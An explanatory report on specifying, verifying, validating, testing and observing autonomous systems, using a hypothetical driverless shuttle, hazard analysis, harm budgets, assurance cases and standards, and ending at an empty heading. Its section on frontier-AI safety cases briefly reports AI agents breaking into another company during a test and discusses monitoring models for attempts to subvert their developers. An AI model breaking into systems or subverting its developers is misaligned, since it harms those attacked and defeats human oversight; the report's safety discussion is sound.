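# Specification, verification, validation, testing and observability of AI systems, and the failure each one prevents

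## What the five disciplines are and what each one establishes

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own course of action, such as a driverless vehicle or a drone that finds its own way home through a mine. Engineers rely on five disciplines to judge whether such a system is fit for its job before people use it. Specification means writing down what the system must and must not do, precisely enough that anyone can judge whether a given behaviour complies; the resulting statement is also called a specification. Verification means showing that the system as built meets its specification. Validation means showing that a system that meets its specification does what people need in its real setting. Testing means running the system on chosen inputs and judging the results. Observability is how well someone outside the system can infer what happens inside it from its outputs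 and records.

The five disciplines predate artificial intelligence, and most of what they involve also applies to ordinary software, such as a payroll program. Autonomy changes who catches the mistakes, because a human operator notices many faults and works around them. Without that operator, responsibility for safety shifts from the user to the designer, the developer and the tester, according to the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025).

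A hypothetical driverless shuttle illustrates the differences. It travels at 8 metres per second, about 29 km/h. When a person steps into its path, the shuttle takes 0.5 seconds to react, covering 0.5 × 8 = 4 metres. It then brakes at 4 m/s². The braking distance from speed v at deceleration a is v²/2a, here 64/8 = 8 metres, so the shuttle stops in 4 + 8 = 12 metres.

The braking half of that sum is easy to trust because anyone with a track and a tape measure can check it. The reaction half depends on perception, which turns camera images and other sensor readings into a list of objects around the vehicle. The shuttle's perception is a learned component, so its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. If it reports the person half a second late, the stopping distance grows to 16 metres, and if it never reports the person, the shuttle will not brake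 for them.

### Where the terms come from

Barry Boehm, a software engineer at the American defence contractor TRW, gave verification and validation their best-known definitions. The textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* credits his 1984 article with two questions. An engineer doing verification asks "am I building the product right?", and one doing validation asks "am I building the right product?" Boehm had already discussed both in *Guidelines for verifying and validating software requirements and design specifications* (1979).

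Boehm (1979) explained most plainly why he cared about the second question in another paper of that year, *Software Engineering*. He argued that engineers who turn an arbitrary specification into a correct program have not met their full responsibility, because they also have to make sure that the result is useful. One of his examples was an order-processing project that did structured programming beautifully but spent too little effort on what the system was for. The finished system was more error-prone and more frustrating than the clumsy manual procedure it replaced.

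The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers standardized verification and validation for software in standard 1012 (IEEE, 1986). The 2004 edition describes two determinations: whether the products of each development activity conform to the requirements of that activity, and whether the software satisfies its intended use (IEEE, 2004). The first determination covers checking a design document against the requirements as well as checking finished code against the design.

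The term "observability" comes from control theory. Around 1960, Rudolf Kalman asked when an engineer can work out a system's internal state from its outputs alone. Software engineers later borrowed the word and gave it a looser meaning.

Specification and testing are too old to have a founder, but people saw early that each depends on the other. In a 1961 paper that Boehm later quoted, W. A. Hosier drew on American command-and-control projects to warn that it is easy to write a specification that nobody can show has been met. His example was a program that must "satisfactorily process all input traffic". Eighteen years after Hosier's paper, Boehm read fifty term papers in which his students described recent software projects around Los Angeles. He judged that about half the time the project teams had still not learned lessons of this kind. In one project, requirements with phrases like "appropriate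 response" were still there after a design review that took weeks.

### Why the five are not parallel

It is tempting to picture five boxes to tick in a row. The disciplines don't work like that.

The other four disciplines depend on the specification. Boehm (1983) argues in *Seven Basic Principles of Software Engineering* that testing is impossible without a good requirements specification, because there is nothing to test against. Testers can still run the shuttle at a dummy and observe the result, but they can't tell whether a stop at 13 metres is a pass or a fail unless someone specified the required distance beforehand.

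Testing is a method that supplies evidence for both of Boehm's questions. Engineers are doing verification when they place a dummy 12 metres ahead of the shuttle on a closed track, and validation when they run the shuttle on its real route among the people who live there. Evidence for both questions can also come without testing. Verification can use mathematical proof or a reading of the code. For validation, Boehm recommended prototypes, simulations, long reviews and draft user manuals written early in the design, so that users could find out what the system would do for them. He noted that a validation plan covers much more than the usual test plan.

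Testing doesn't find every error either. Boehm reported studies by Howden that applied eight methods of testing and analysis to the same programs, which contained 28 errors in total. Path testing, which exercises whole routes through a program, found the most, 18. Branch testing, which exercises each decision in the program, found 6. The figures are old, but the results varied so much by method that a customer told only "we tested it" would have learned very little.

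Unlike the other disciplines, observability is a property of the system rather than something people do to it. Designers have to build it in, and the other disciplines then use it. The Department of Defense guidebook's glossary defines runtime monitoring as a lightweight form of verification in which engineers observe a program's internal operations or its interactions with its surroundings to see whether it meets its specification. Runtime monitoring continues verification after release, but it can check only what the system exposes.

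There is some evidence from aviation that the checking of requirements fails more often than verification. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain that engineers of critical systems such as aircraft flight controls first describe the environment, write requirements, and look for hazards (states of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions). The engineers then write safety requirements and check that these deal with every hazard. After that, they specify how the system will work, build it, verify it, and gather the evidence into an assurance case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe. Bloomfield and Rushby say that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification, even though the methods are mostly code review, static analysis and testing. They attribute all the failures to the checking of requirements.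 For example, before the two fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving the MCAS flight-control software, the developers had not dealt with the likelihood and the hazards of a fault in a single sensor.

An organisation can do verification very well and still kill people if the specification it verifies against is wrong. Thorough verification is still necessary. Aviation's verification is slow and expensive, and the industry knows how to do it, which is presumably why it is reliable.

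### The same words, used differently

Organisations define assurance terms differently. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a short guide from the British government's defence laboratory, distinguishes four activities. A test checks one function against pass/fail criteria. An evaluation combines many tests with experimental use to reach an overall judgement. Verification checks a system against a specification, usually through tests, and validation checks it against the end user's need, typically through evaluations.

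The American guidebook combines the first two into a single process, "test and evaluation", which compares a system with its requirements and specifications through testing. Much of that is verification by Dstl's definition. The American definition of verification concerns how well a system meets a requirement, so it allows for degrees, whereas a Dstl test allows only pass or fail. The Department of Defense validates a system against the sponsor's operational need, in the most realistic environment achievable, and allows the assessment of a system that is still only planned. The sponsor who pays for a system may want different things from the end user. A user's complaint counts directly against validation under the British definition, but under the American one it counts only to the extent that the sponsor shares it.

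Some organisations start validation before there is anything to run. NASA validates documents as well as products, checking that the documents define the right behaviours. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly use "requirements validation" to mean checking safety requirements against hazards. These usages fit together well enough if validation happens at least twice, once on the documents and once where people will use the system.

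Machine learning uses "validation" in a different sense: "validation data" is data that developers keep apart from the training examples and use to tune a model. A supplier who says that the shuttle's perception "passed validation" may therefore mean only that it scored well on some held-back images, so it's worth asking which sense they intend. The blurring of the term predates machine learning. In *Validation*, a talk to systems engineers about the term losing its distinct meaning, Armstrong (2011) phrased verification and validation as questions about testing: did you test what you were supposed to test, and did you test the right things?

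### Two earlier divisions made for AI

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark, divides the same subject differently, into verification, validity, security and control. The first two are Boehm's questions almost word for word. Security concerns deliberate manipulation by outsiders. Control concerns whether people can still correct a system that turns out to be wrong once it is operating.

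*Building safe artificial intelligence* (2018), by Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind, uses three categories: specification, robustness and assurance. It distinguishes the ideal specification (what the designers want), the design specification (what they write down and build from) and the revealed specification (what the system actually does). In Boehm's terms, validation checks the design specification against the ideal one, and verification checks the system's behaviour against the design specification. Robustness is the ability to withstand disturbances and attacks. Assurance here means monitoring and controlling a system in operation, which is much narrower than Dstl's use of the word for the whole case that a system deserves trust.

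Compared with these, the fivefold division leaves out control and robustness, which engineers build into a system. Four of the five disciplines produce either a standard for judging the system or evidence about whether it meets that standard. The fifth, observability, only lets people see what the system is doing. An operator could watch the shuttle's perception fail in detail and still have no way to stop the vehicle. People can use the five disciplines to decide whether to trust a system, but making it trustworthy takes further work. The fivefold division does make room for testing and record-keeping, which are both expensive and have no headings of their own in the other two schemes.

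### What learned components change

Pullum writes in *Verification and Validation of Systems in Which AI is a Key Element* that the high-level meanings of verification and validation stay the same when a system contains AI, and that engineers treat the learned part as one more subsystem. However, verification and validation are harder to carry out on such a system.

A programmer wrote the shuttle's brake controller, so a reviewer can trace the requirement to brake at 4 m/s² through the design to the lines of code responsible. The perception component can't be traced this way because it is a very large set of numbers produced by training. Dstl describes the resulting evidence as disconnected, because an engineer can test small behaviours but cannot firmly connect them to the behaviour of the whole. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that showing an implementation meets its specification depends largely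 on understanding how it works in every circumstance, which they think is seldom feasible for learned behaviour.

Part of the specification is also in the training data, which Dstl says partially expresses requirements. The written requirement may say "detect any person", but the component learns from images in which somebody has marked the people. If no image shows a person on a mobility scooter, the data does not match the written requirement, and the shuttle's behaviour will follow the data. Often nobody could write down the full requirement. Pullum reports that when Ishikawa and Yoshioka surveyed engineers in 2019 about what makes machine learning hard to engineer, one of the top answers was the lack of a test oracle, meaning a rule, program or person that can decide whether an output is correct.

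Designers usually choose a learned component because the open environment is too varied for rules, which means that tests will not cover it either. Pullum notes that there is no strong guarantee of when a data set is large enough, and that the data must also cover the conditions in which the system will operate. Simulation helps up to a point. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm for grasping space debris, whose engineers checked 20 requirements by static analysis, in simulation and on a physical testbed. Some requirements that appeared satisfactory in simulation ran into the limits of the real hardware.

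Rechecking software after a modification is an old rule. A US federal standard for software verification and validation plans, published by NIST, the national standards institute, required engineers to repeat selected tasks when the software changed, in as much detail as the complexity and scope of the change warranted. This works when small edits have small effects, which retraining does not guarantee. Engineers say "change anything, change everything". For example, adding a thousand pictures of cyclists to the training data may make the component worse at seeing pushchairs. Dstl therefore calls for new tests after every change to the data, the algorithm or the computing hardware. Hardware matters because the computer in a vehicle may store numbers less precisely than the one that trained the model.

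For some systems, designers can use rules instead of learned components. Farrell and colleagues describe the choice as a compromise, since rule-based approaches are often more transparent and easier to verify, while learned ones typically scale up better. One of their cases is a triage assistant that a team developed with clinicians and patients in York and Scarborough. It follows rules specified by clinicians so that doctors can examine how it reached a suggestion. Designers of a shuttle that has to recognise people in camera images don't really have that option.

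### The failure that each discipline prevents

| Discipline | Question answered | Typical evidence | Failure when missing | First visible sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | What must the system do, and what must it never do? | Written requirements with measurable limits | The system pursues a wrong objective | Good scores alongside behaviour that nobody wanted |
| Verification | Does the system as built meet its specification? | Proofs, code reviews, analyses, test results for each requirement | The built system departs from its specification | A measurement outside a stated limit |
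| Validation | Does a system that meets its specification do what people need where they use it? | Reviews of requirements against hazards, user studies, trials in the real setting | A system correct on paper and unfit in use | Every requirement passes, yet users complain or work around the system |
| Testing | On which inputs does the system fail? | Results on ordinary, rare and hostile inputs, with a record of what the tests covered | Undetected vulnerabilities and rare faults | A failure in service on an input unlike any in the tests |
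| Observability | What is the system doing, and why? | Logs, sensor recordings, internal states, alarms | Black-box failures that nobody notices or can explain | An outsider reports the incident first, or investigators cannot reconstruct it |

The last column needs some caution, because the same event can have any of these causes. Suppose the shuttle hits somebody. Perhaps its specification limited harsh braking for the passengers' comfort and made no exception for emergencies, so the shuttle braked at 2 m/s², as specified, and needed 20 metres to stop. Perhaps the specification was sound and allowed half a second for perception, but perception took a full second on the vehicle's own computer, where nobody had measured it. Perhaps the shuttle stopped in 12 metres, as specified, but a hedge on the route hid people until they were 10 metres away. It would then have been moving at 4 m/s when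 it reached the person, and checking it against the specification would not have helped. Or perhaps the person was carrying a large sheet of cardboard, and no test had included anything similar.

The four collisions look much alike to a bystander, but each needs a different repair: rewriting the requirement, speeding up the computer, slowing the shuttle near the hedge, or collecting new data and retraining. If the shuttle recorded only its speed and brake pressure, the investigators can probably recognise the gentle braking. They will struggle to tell whether the perception component ran slowly or failed to recognise the person until too late, and they may well retrain it when the only fault was a slow computer.

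## Planning the programme from hazards to evidence

When investigators cannot tell whether the computer was slow or failed to recognise a pedestrian, it is usually because nobody decided in advance which records they would need. Planners therefore start an assurance programme by listing the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then turn the hazards into constraints and agree on how much harm is tolerable. They need all of this before they can decide which discipline has to support each claim.

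### Finding the hazards

Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a widely used method for this. The *STPA Handbook* (2018), which she wrote with John Thomas, divides the work into four steps.

The analysts begin with losses, meaning outcomes the people affected would find unacceptable. For the shuttle, these include injury to a passenger or to someone in the street. The analysts then list hazards, which are states of the whole system, such as the shuttle being too close to a person in its path to stop in time, or braking harder than a standing passenger can withstand. A broken camera doesn't belong on the list because it is a cause of a hazard.

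Reversing a hazard gives a safety constraint: the shuttle must always be able to stop before it reaches a person in its path. So beside the hedge that hides people until they are 10 metres away, the shuttle has to slow to about 7 m/s. At that speed it stops in 3.5 + 6.1 = 9.6 metres.

In the second step, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback comes back. The shuttle's decision logic commands the brakes and receives a list of objects from perception. A remote supervisor can order a stop and sees video. The operating company sets speed limits and sends out software updates. It helps to include more than the vehicle in this diagram, since Bloomfield and Rushby count drawing the boundary around the equipment or the algorithm alone as a cause of failure in complex systems. For example, a faulty update could disable every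 shuttle overnight, and analysts would miss that hazard in a diagram of the vehicle alone.

The third step takes each command in the diagram and asks how it could be unsafe. STPA provides four ways to look.

| How a command can be unsafe | The shuttle's brake command |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | A person is 12 metres ahead and the decision logic sends nothing |
| The controller gives it when it should not | The logic orders a full stop for a drifting plastic bag, and a standing passenger falls |
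| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The command arrives a full second after the person steps out |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The logic releases the brakes while the person is still in front |

Finally, the analysts ask why each of these might happen. The brakes might release early, for example, because the person bent down to pick up a phone, the perception system stopped detecting them, and the decision logic treated the path as clear. The brakes and the logic would both have worked as designed. The remedy is a new constraint requiring the shuttle to stay still for some seconds after a person disappears from the object list. Analysts who had only listed parts that might break would probably have missed this cause, which is the main argument for STPA over older methods that start from component failures.

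Engineers must also redo the analysis when the design changes. In his notes on assurance, Rushby of SRI International describes how Boeing first designed MCAS, the software involved in the two 737 crashes, to act only when both the angle at which air met the wing and the g-force passed a limit. Boeing later dropped the g-force condition so that MCAS would act in gentler manoeuvres, which meant that a single faulty angle sensor could trigger it in routine flight. Safety measures can introduce hazards too. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, engineers who add a fire-suppression system to an electronics bay must consider what happens when that system fails.

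STPA produces no probabilities, and no analyst can prove that a list of hazards is complete. Rushby mentions hearing of one set of scenarios in which 26 cases covered half of all pedestrian accidents, while the other half took 5,287. Nuclear engineers cannot list every possible event, so they agree on a justified worst case, such as the largest credible tsunami, and design for that. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend the same approach for AI but admit that the worst cases may be hard to enumerate.

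### Dividing a tolerable rate of harm

Somebody has to decide how many collisions are too many. Bloomfield and Rushby call this a social and political question, because the answer depends on who bears the risk and who benefits. They note that people seem to tolerate deaths from cars more than deaths from aviation or rail. They also report a judgement that death by autonomous vehicle is 100 times less tolerable than death in an accident caused by a human driver.

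Suppose the city and the operator settle on at most 1 pedestrian strike per 100,000 operating hours. People step into the shuttle's path about once every 10 hours. Each time this happens is a demand, meaning a safety function has to act. The shuttle will face about 10,000 demands in 100,000 hours, so it may fail on at most 1 in 10,000. This assumes that every failure ends in a strike, which is pessimistic because some people will jump out of the way.

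For comparison, Rushby puts the American rate of fatal accidents with human drivers at a little over 10 per billion miles, and suggests 5 per billion as a target for self-driving cars. At 20 miles per hour, that is one fatal accident per 10 million hours. The shuttle's target covers strikes of any severity, so meeting it would also meet Rushby's only if no more than 1 strike in 100 were fatal. A fleet of fifty shuttles, each running 4,000 hours a year, would be allowed two strikes a year, which the city may not have realised when it agreed to the rate.

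The planners now divide the 10 permitted failures among the parts that have to work.

| Claim | Failures allowed per 100,000 demands | Discipline that carries most weight | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception reports the person in time | 6 | Testing | Results on staged, recorded and simulated crossings |
| The decision logic orders the stop | 1 | Verification | Proof or review of the code |
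| The brakes deliver 4 m/s² | 1 | Verification | Track measurements, maintenance records |
| Nothing else defeats the stop | 2 (reserve) | Observability | Records of incidents and near misses |

Specification sets the limits in these claims, such as half a second for the reaction. Validation has to support the rate of one demand per 10 hours, because that rate can be confirmed only on the real route.

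The planners have to choose the split, because the arithmetic would allow others. Perception gets the largest share because it is the hardest part to make reliable. Brakes get less because engineers know how to get strong evidence about them. The reserve covers anything the planners forgot and routine problems such as bad updates, which Bloomfield and Rushby say also use up a risk budget. If the planners allow nothing for bad updates, they are in effect assuming that updates never go wrong.

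Adding the shares is safe even if the failures are related, because the total never understates the chance that at least one part fails. Multiplying failure probabilities is riskier, because the result is right only if the failures are independent. A designer might fit two perception systems that each miss 1 person in 100 and claim that both will miss the same person only 1 time in 10,000, but a low sun may well blind both. Bloomfield and Rushby think that diverse backups raise reliability, but that it is hard to say by how much.

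The evidence gathered before a pilot affects how much future operation a clean pilot can support, which is a reason not to skip the division and just drive the shuttle until the record looks good. Rushby makes this argument, drawing on work by Strigini, Povyakalo and Bishop. If people know only that a system has run for some period without failure, they can barely expect it to last the same period again. If earlier analysis has already made them 90% confident that it contains no faults, they can expect about ten times the period. A clean pilot of 2,000 hours would then support 2,000 more hours in the first case and about 20,000 in the second. Nobody will be 90% confident that a learned perception component is free of faults, so the shuttle's multiplier will be smaller.

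### Writing the assurance case

An assurance case, or "safety case" under its older and narrower name, should let an outsider attack every step of the argument. A small one for the shuttle might look like this:

- C1. On its route, in all service hours, the shuttle strikes at most 1 pedestrian per 100,000 hours. Argument: multiply demands per hour by failures per demand.
  - C2. People enter its path at most once per 10 hours. Evidence: a two-week camera count in August.
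  - C3. It fails on at most 10 demands in 100,000. Argument: add up the shares.
    - C4. Perception fails on at most 6. Evidence: 50,000 test crossings in daylight, with no misses.
    - C5. The decision logic fails on at most 1. Evidence: a proof that it orders a stop whenever perception reports a person in the path.
    - C6. The brakes fail on at most 1. Evidence: track measurements and maintenance records.
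    - C7. Everything else fails on at most 2. Evidence: none yet.

The gap at C7 is obvious, but the problem with C4 is harder to see. Bloomfield and Rushby want each step to be deductive, meaning that if the lower claims are true, the upper one must be too. C1 covers all service hours, but the tests behind C4 took place in daylight. If the shuttle also runs on winter evenings, C1 could be false even if the tests are all genuine. The tree makes this problem easier to notice because it puts "daylight" directly under the broader claim, whereas a 300-page report might mention it only in an appendix about camera settings.

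The evidence for C2 has a similar weakness, since August is a school holiday. If twice as many people step out in term time, there will be 20,000 demands in 100,000 hours, and a shuttle that meets C3 exactly will still hit two people. To bring that back to one, the planners would have to halve every share in the budget or slow the shuttle outside the school.

Rushby suggests judging the steps further up the branches as a matter of logic, and the evidence at the ends as a matter of knowledge, such as how good the count was and whether a test crossing resembles a real one. Bloomfield and Rushby add that the finished case should show how safe the system is and how confident people can be in that assessment, where being 95% confident means expecting to be wrong one time in twenty.

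They also rank arguments by strength. An engineer can answer the fear that a civil nuclear reactor could explode like a bomb by saying that the core doesn't contain enough fissile material, or by calculating that a meltdown is very unlikely to bring the material together in the wrong way. The first argument is much stronger because it doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of a small probability. The shuttle's planners should look for similar arguments, such as that a fence along the hedge keeps people out of the road, before they pay for another 50,000 crossings.

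### What the standards require

Three documents from the International Organization for Standardization apply to road vehicles and differ mainly in the kind of failure they address. ISO 26262 concerns malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. Developers rate each hazardous event by its severity, how often the situation arises, and how well the people involved could control it. Together, the ratings determine an integrity level from A to D, with D requiring the strictest methods. The shuttle has no driver to take control, so its ratings will tend to be high.

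ISO 21448 covers harm from functions that work as designed but aren't good enough for the situation, such as a shuttle's failure to recognise a person behind a sheet of cardboard. It also covers harm from misuse that developers could have foreseen. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends ISO 21448 and ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions, to AI components and deals with matters such as the choice of training data.

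UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is organised around the safety case. It prescribes few methods, but it lists many topics that developers must either address or justify leaving out, and it calls for an independent assessment. The University of York's AMLAS method covers only the learned component. It takes safety requirements from the wider system and has six stages, from scoping to deployment, each of which produces part of the safety argument.

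The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a professional network, takes a broader view in *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (2022). It groups its objectives by whether they apply to a single computation, such as classifying an image, to the architecture around it, such as sensor checks, or to the whole platform. One platform objective is that somebody has defined acceptably safe behaviour. Developers may organise the work as they like, provided they produce evidence for each objective or justify treating it lightly. SCSC says the objectives rest more on theory than on practice and does not yet consider them "proven through use".

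The EU AI Act legally requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, control the quality of their data, document the system, have it keep logs, allow for human oversight, and achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026), an amending law has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The Act largely leaves road vehicles to the EU's vehicle-approval rules, which are meant to bring in equivalent requirements.

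| Document | What it examines | Who sets the numerical limit |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions of vehicle electronics | The standard, for random hardware faults only |
| ISO 21448 | Functions that work as designed but fall short | The developer, with a justification |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI components in road vehicles | The developer, from the vehicle's safety requirements |
| UL 4600 | The whole autonomous product and its safety case | The developer, with a justification |
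| AMLAS | One learned component | The wider system's safety process |
| SCSC objectives | Computation, architecture and platform | The developer |
| EU AI Act | High-risk AI systems and their providers | Nobody; the Act demands an "appropriate" level |

None of these documents would give the shuttle's planners the figure of 1 strike per 100,000 hours. They have to bring it with them.

### Rules or goals

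Standards can prescribe what developers must do or, if they are goal-based, what developers must show. With prescriptive rules, an inspector can check compliance without being an expert in the design, two suppliers get the same treatment, and a small company can find out what it must do by reading. Aviation, which has a strong record in verification, relies heavily on such rules for its software.

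Rules fit badly when the technology changes. For the most critical aircraft software, developers must show that their tests exercise every condition in every decision in the code. On a hand-written brake controller, this rule exposes code that no test has reached. But a neural network performs nearly the same arithmetic on every image, so a few images would satisfy the rule, and developers would learn almost nothing about whether the network detects people with cardboard. A goal-based standard would require them to argue that the perception system detects such people, and an assessor could reject the argument.

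The weak point of goals is that they depend on that assessor being competent and hard to intimidate. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish arguments about compliance, behaviour and vulnerabilities. They hold that a system that could cause very serious harm needs all three, and that the arguments about behaviour are more compelling. For the shuttle, a sensible mixture would be rules for the brakes and their software, and goals for perception.

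### Cases written to confirm a decision

The main criticism of assurance cases is that people can write one to justify a decision they have already taken. An assurance case can make gaps visible, but that does not help if everybody expects it to conclude that the system is safe. This happened with the Royal Air Force's Nimrod patrol aircraft. In 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people aboard died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that those involved in the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe anyway because the type had flown for some thirty years, and that the work had turned into paperwork. The contractor had left about 40% of the hazards open.

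Bloomfield and Rushby accept the danger and name complacency and confirmation bias as the primary hazards of assurance. To counter them, they include doubts in the assurance case. A defeater is a claim that expresses a doubt about part of the argument, for example that the perception system classifies a person carrying a large board as street furniture. Before the case is complete, the developers must refute each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk. Refuted defeaters stay on file so that a later assessor with the same doubt can see how the developers answered it. Someone can also write a counter-case, which argues that the system is unsafe.

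They apply a related test to evidence by asking whether it also fits the opposite claim. Suppose the shuttle completes its 2,000-hour pilot without hitting anyone. A shuttle that exactly meets the target has about a 98% chance of doing that, and one that is ten times as dangerous still has about an 82% chance, so a clean pilot hardly distinguishes the two.

The second part of the reply is independent review, and Bloomfield and Rushby want more independence as the stakes rise. A developer who wants approval can still write weak defeaters and choose an agreeable reviewer. Bloomfield and Rushby argue from long experience, not from a trial that compares cases with and without defeaters, so it is hard to say how much these measures help.

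### Safety cases for frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed that developers of these models adopt safety cases, a method already familiar in six British industries. In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl, Sett and colleagues argued that the method could support both self-regulation by companies and government regulation.

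Safety cases are awkward to apply to general-purpose models. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to a given context, and a general-purpose model has no single context. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that much of the hazard analysis falls to whoever builds an application on the model. They also criticise the corporate and national frameworks they examined for relying on weak evidence, such as attacks by friendly testers, and on adjusting the model itself, which they compare to a fox guarding a henhouse.

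OpenAI moved towards safety cases after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. On 28 September it proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and says it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

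Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, sets out the procedure. The documentation must cover the model's training, the sealed environment it runs in, and live monitoring. Someone from another team looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissenting report, to which the training team must respond. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the run. If a newly discovered problem might invalidate the case, a plan to pause all affected runs takes effect. This is recognisably Bloomfield and Rushby's remedy, with the dissenting report in place of defeaters, and it no longer relies only on adjusting the model. However, the reviewers with a veto all work for OpenAI. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines also leave out deployment. By 18 November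 the company was describing safety cases as a process it had introduced, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model needs a safety review before each move from research to internal use to public release.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the guidelines as far better than current practice, but doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wanted to count it as an incident when a model tries to misbehave, even if a safeguard stops it.

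Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects to letting safety cases determine how fast companies advance. He argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Auditors would therefore have to rely on unprincipled judgements under strong commercial pressure, and dangerous work would continue with their approval. He also objects that checks at deployment come too late and do nothing about theft of the model or the methods behind it. OpenAI's guidelines partly answer the objection about timing because they apply during training, but they don't address the missing science. Westover would limit AI research directly, for instance by restricting computing power, while that science develops.

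Outside assessors could reduce the problem of a company approving its own argument. OpenAI signed agreements with four of them in November, as Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One, Apollo Research, will examine claims that could go in a tree like the shuttle's, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so.

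## Writing a specification the system can be judged against

The shuttle's planners concluded from hazard analysis that the shuttle must always be able to stop before it reaches a person in its path. Nobody can check a recorded journey against this constraint yet, because the planners haven't decided how wide the path is, how much room to leave, or whether the rule applies on ice.

### From an intention to a requirement

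The planners begin by listing the people the shuttle affects: passengers, people on the street, drivers behind it and the remote supervisor. Their needs conflict. Someone who steps off the kerb needs the shuttle to brake as hard as it can, but braking at 4 m/s² may make a standing passenger fall. So the planners limit braking to 2 m/s² for ordinary stops and 4 m/s² when a person is in the path.

Next they state the operating domain, the conditions in which the shuttle is meant to work. It covers one mapped loop of 3 km, speeds up to 8 m/s, daylight or working street lights, and rain but not snow or ice. Each limit needs a reason. Ice is excluded because it could halve the braking and increase the stopping distance from 12 metres to 20.

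Each limit also needs somebody or something to enforce it. Uber tested automated cars in Tempe, Arizona, until 2018, when one killed a pedestrian. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes the operating domain. Uber limited the cars to premapped routes and 45 mph, and excluded highways, heavy rain and snow. The software would not start away from a mapped route, but the human operator had to notice the weather. The shuttle has no operator on board, so the planners must give that job to a sensor or to the remote supervisor.

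The specification also has to cover what the shuttle does when it is outside its domain. Uber's software warned the operator before the car left the mapped area, and slowed the car gradually if the operator did nothing. If snow starts falling on its route, the shuttle could slow to 3 m/s, pull in at the next marked stopping place and call the supervisor. At that speed it can stop within 4 metres even with half the grip. Stopping immediately would be simpler to specify, but the shuttle could block a fire station.

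The planners then write down what the shuttle must never do. Their draft reads "never be within 2 m of a person". A shuttle breaks this rule whenever it carries passengers, or when it is parked and someone walks up to it. The alternative, "never collide", is too easy to satisfy, because a shuttle that never moves complies with it.

The first draft needs to be restricted to situations the shuttle controls. In the revised version, whenever the shuttle moves faster than 0.1 m/s, its front must be at least 2 metres from any person in its path. The path is the strip of road the shuttle will cover on its planned route, plus half a metre on each side. The speed threshold allows for wheel sensors that register slight movement when the shuttle is at rest.

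Besides "never collide", the specification needs a requirement to move. Whenever the shuttle is free to go for 10 consecutive seconds, it must move at some point during them. "Free to go" means the doors are shut, the path is clear and nobody has ordered it to wait.

If someone steps out 8 metres ahead of a shuttle at full speed, it can't stop in time. So the 2-metre rule can apply only when the person comes into view at least the stopping distance plus 2 metres ahead, which is 14 metres at full speed. For anyone closer, the shuttle must apply full braking within half a second and keep braking until it stops, even if a collision is certain. In the 8-metre case, it would then hit the person at 5.7 m/s instead of 8 m/s, with half the energy.

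### Requirements on the learned component

The harm budget allows perception to miss 6 people in every 100,000 who step into the path. The planners should count these misses per encounter, not per image. Even if perception misses people in only 1% of images, many of those misses may occur in the same encounter, because a person behind a sheet of cardboard may be unrecognisable in every image.

An average can also hide a component's poor performance for one group of people. Suppose wheelchair users make up 1 in 100 of the people who cross, and perception misses 1 in 200 of them. That adds only 5 misses per 100,000 encounters, so the shuttle could still meet its overall limit even though perception would miss wheelchair users at more than 80 times the permitted rate. The specification therefore needs a limit for each group it names.

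The specification also needs a limit on false alarms, such as one needless emergency stop per 100 hours. Otherwise a component that reports a person in every image would pass, because it never misses anyone.

Engineers can check the training data against requirements before training starts. For the shuttle, the requirements might set a minimum number of different people for each group, distance and lighting condition in the operating domain. They might also require that two people mark each image separately and that no street used for training appears in the test data. Data that meets these requirements can still produce a poor component, so the accuracy limits remain necessary. If the component learns from rewards, the scoring rule also acts as a specification.

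### Signal temporal logic and its margin

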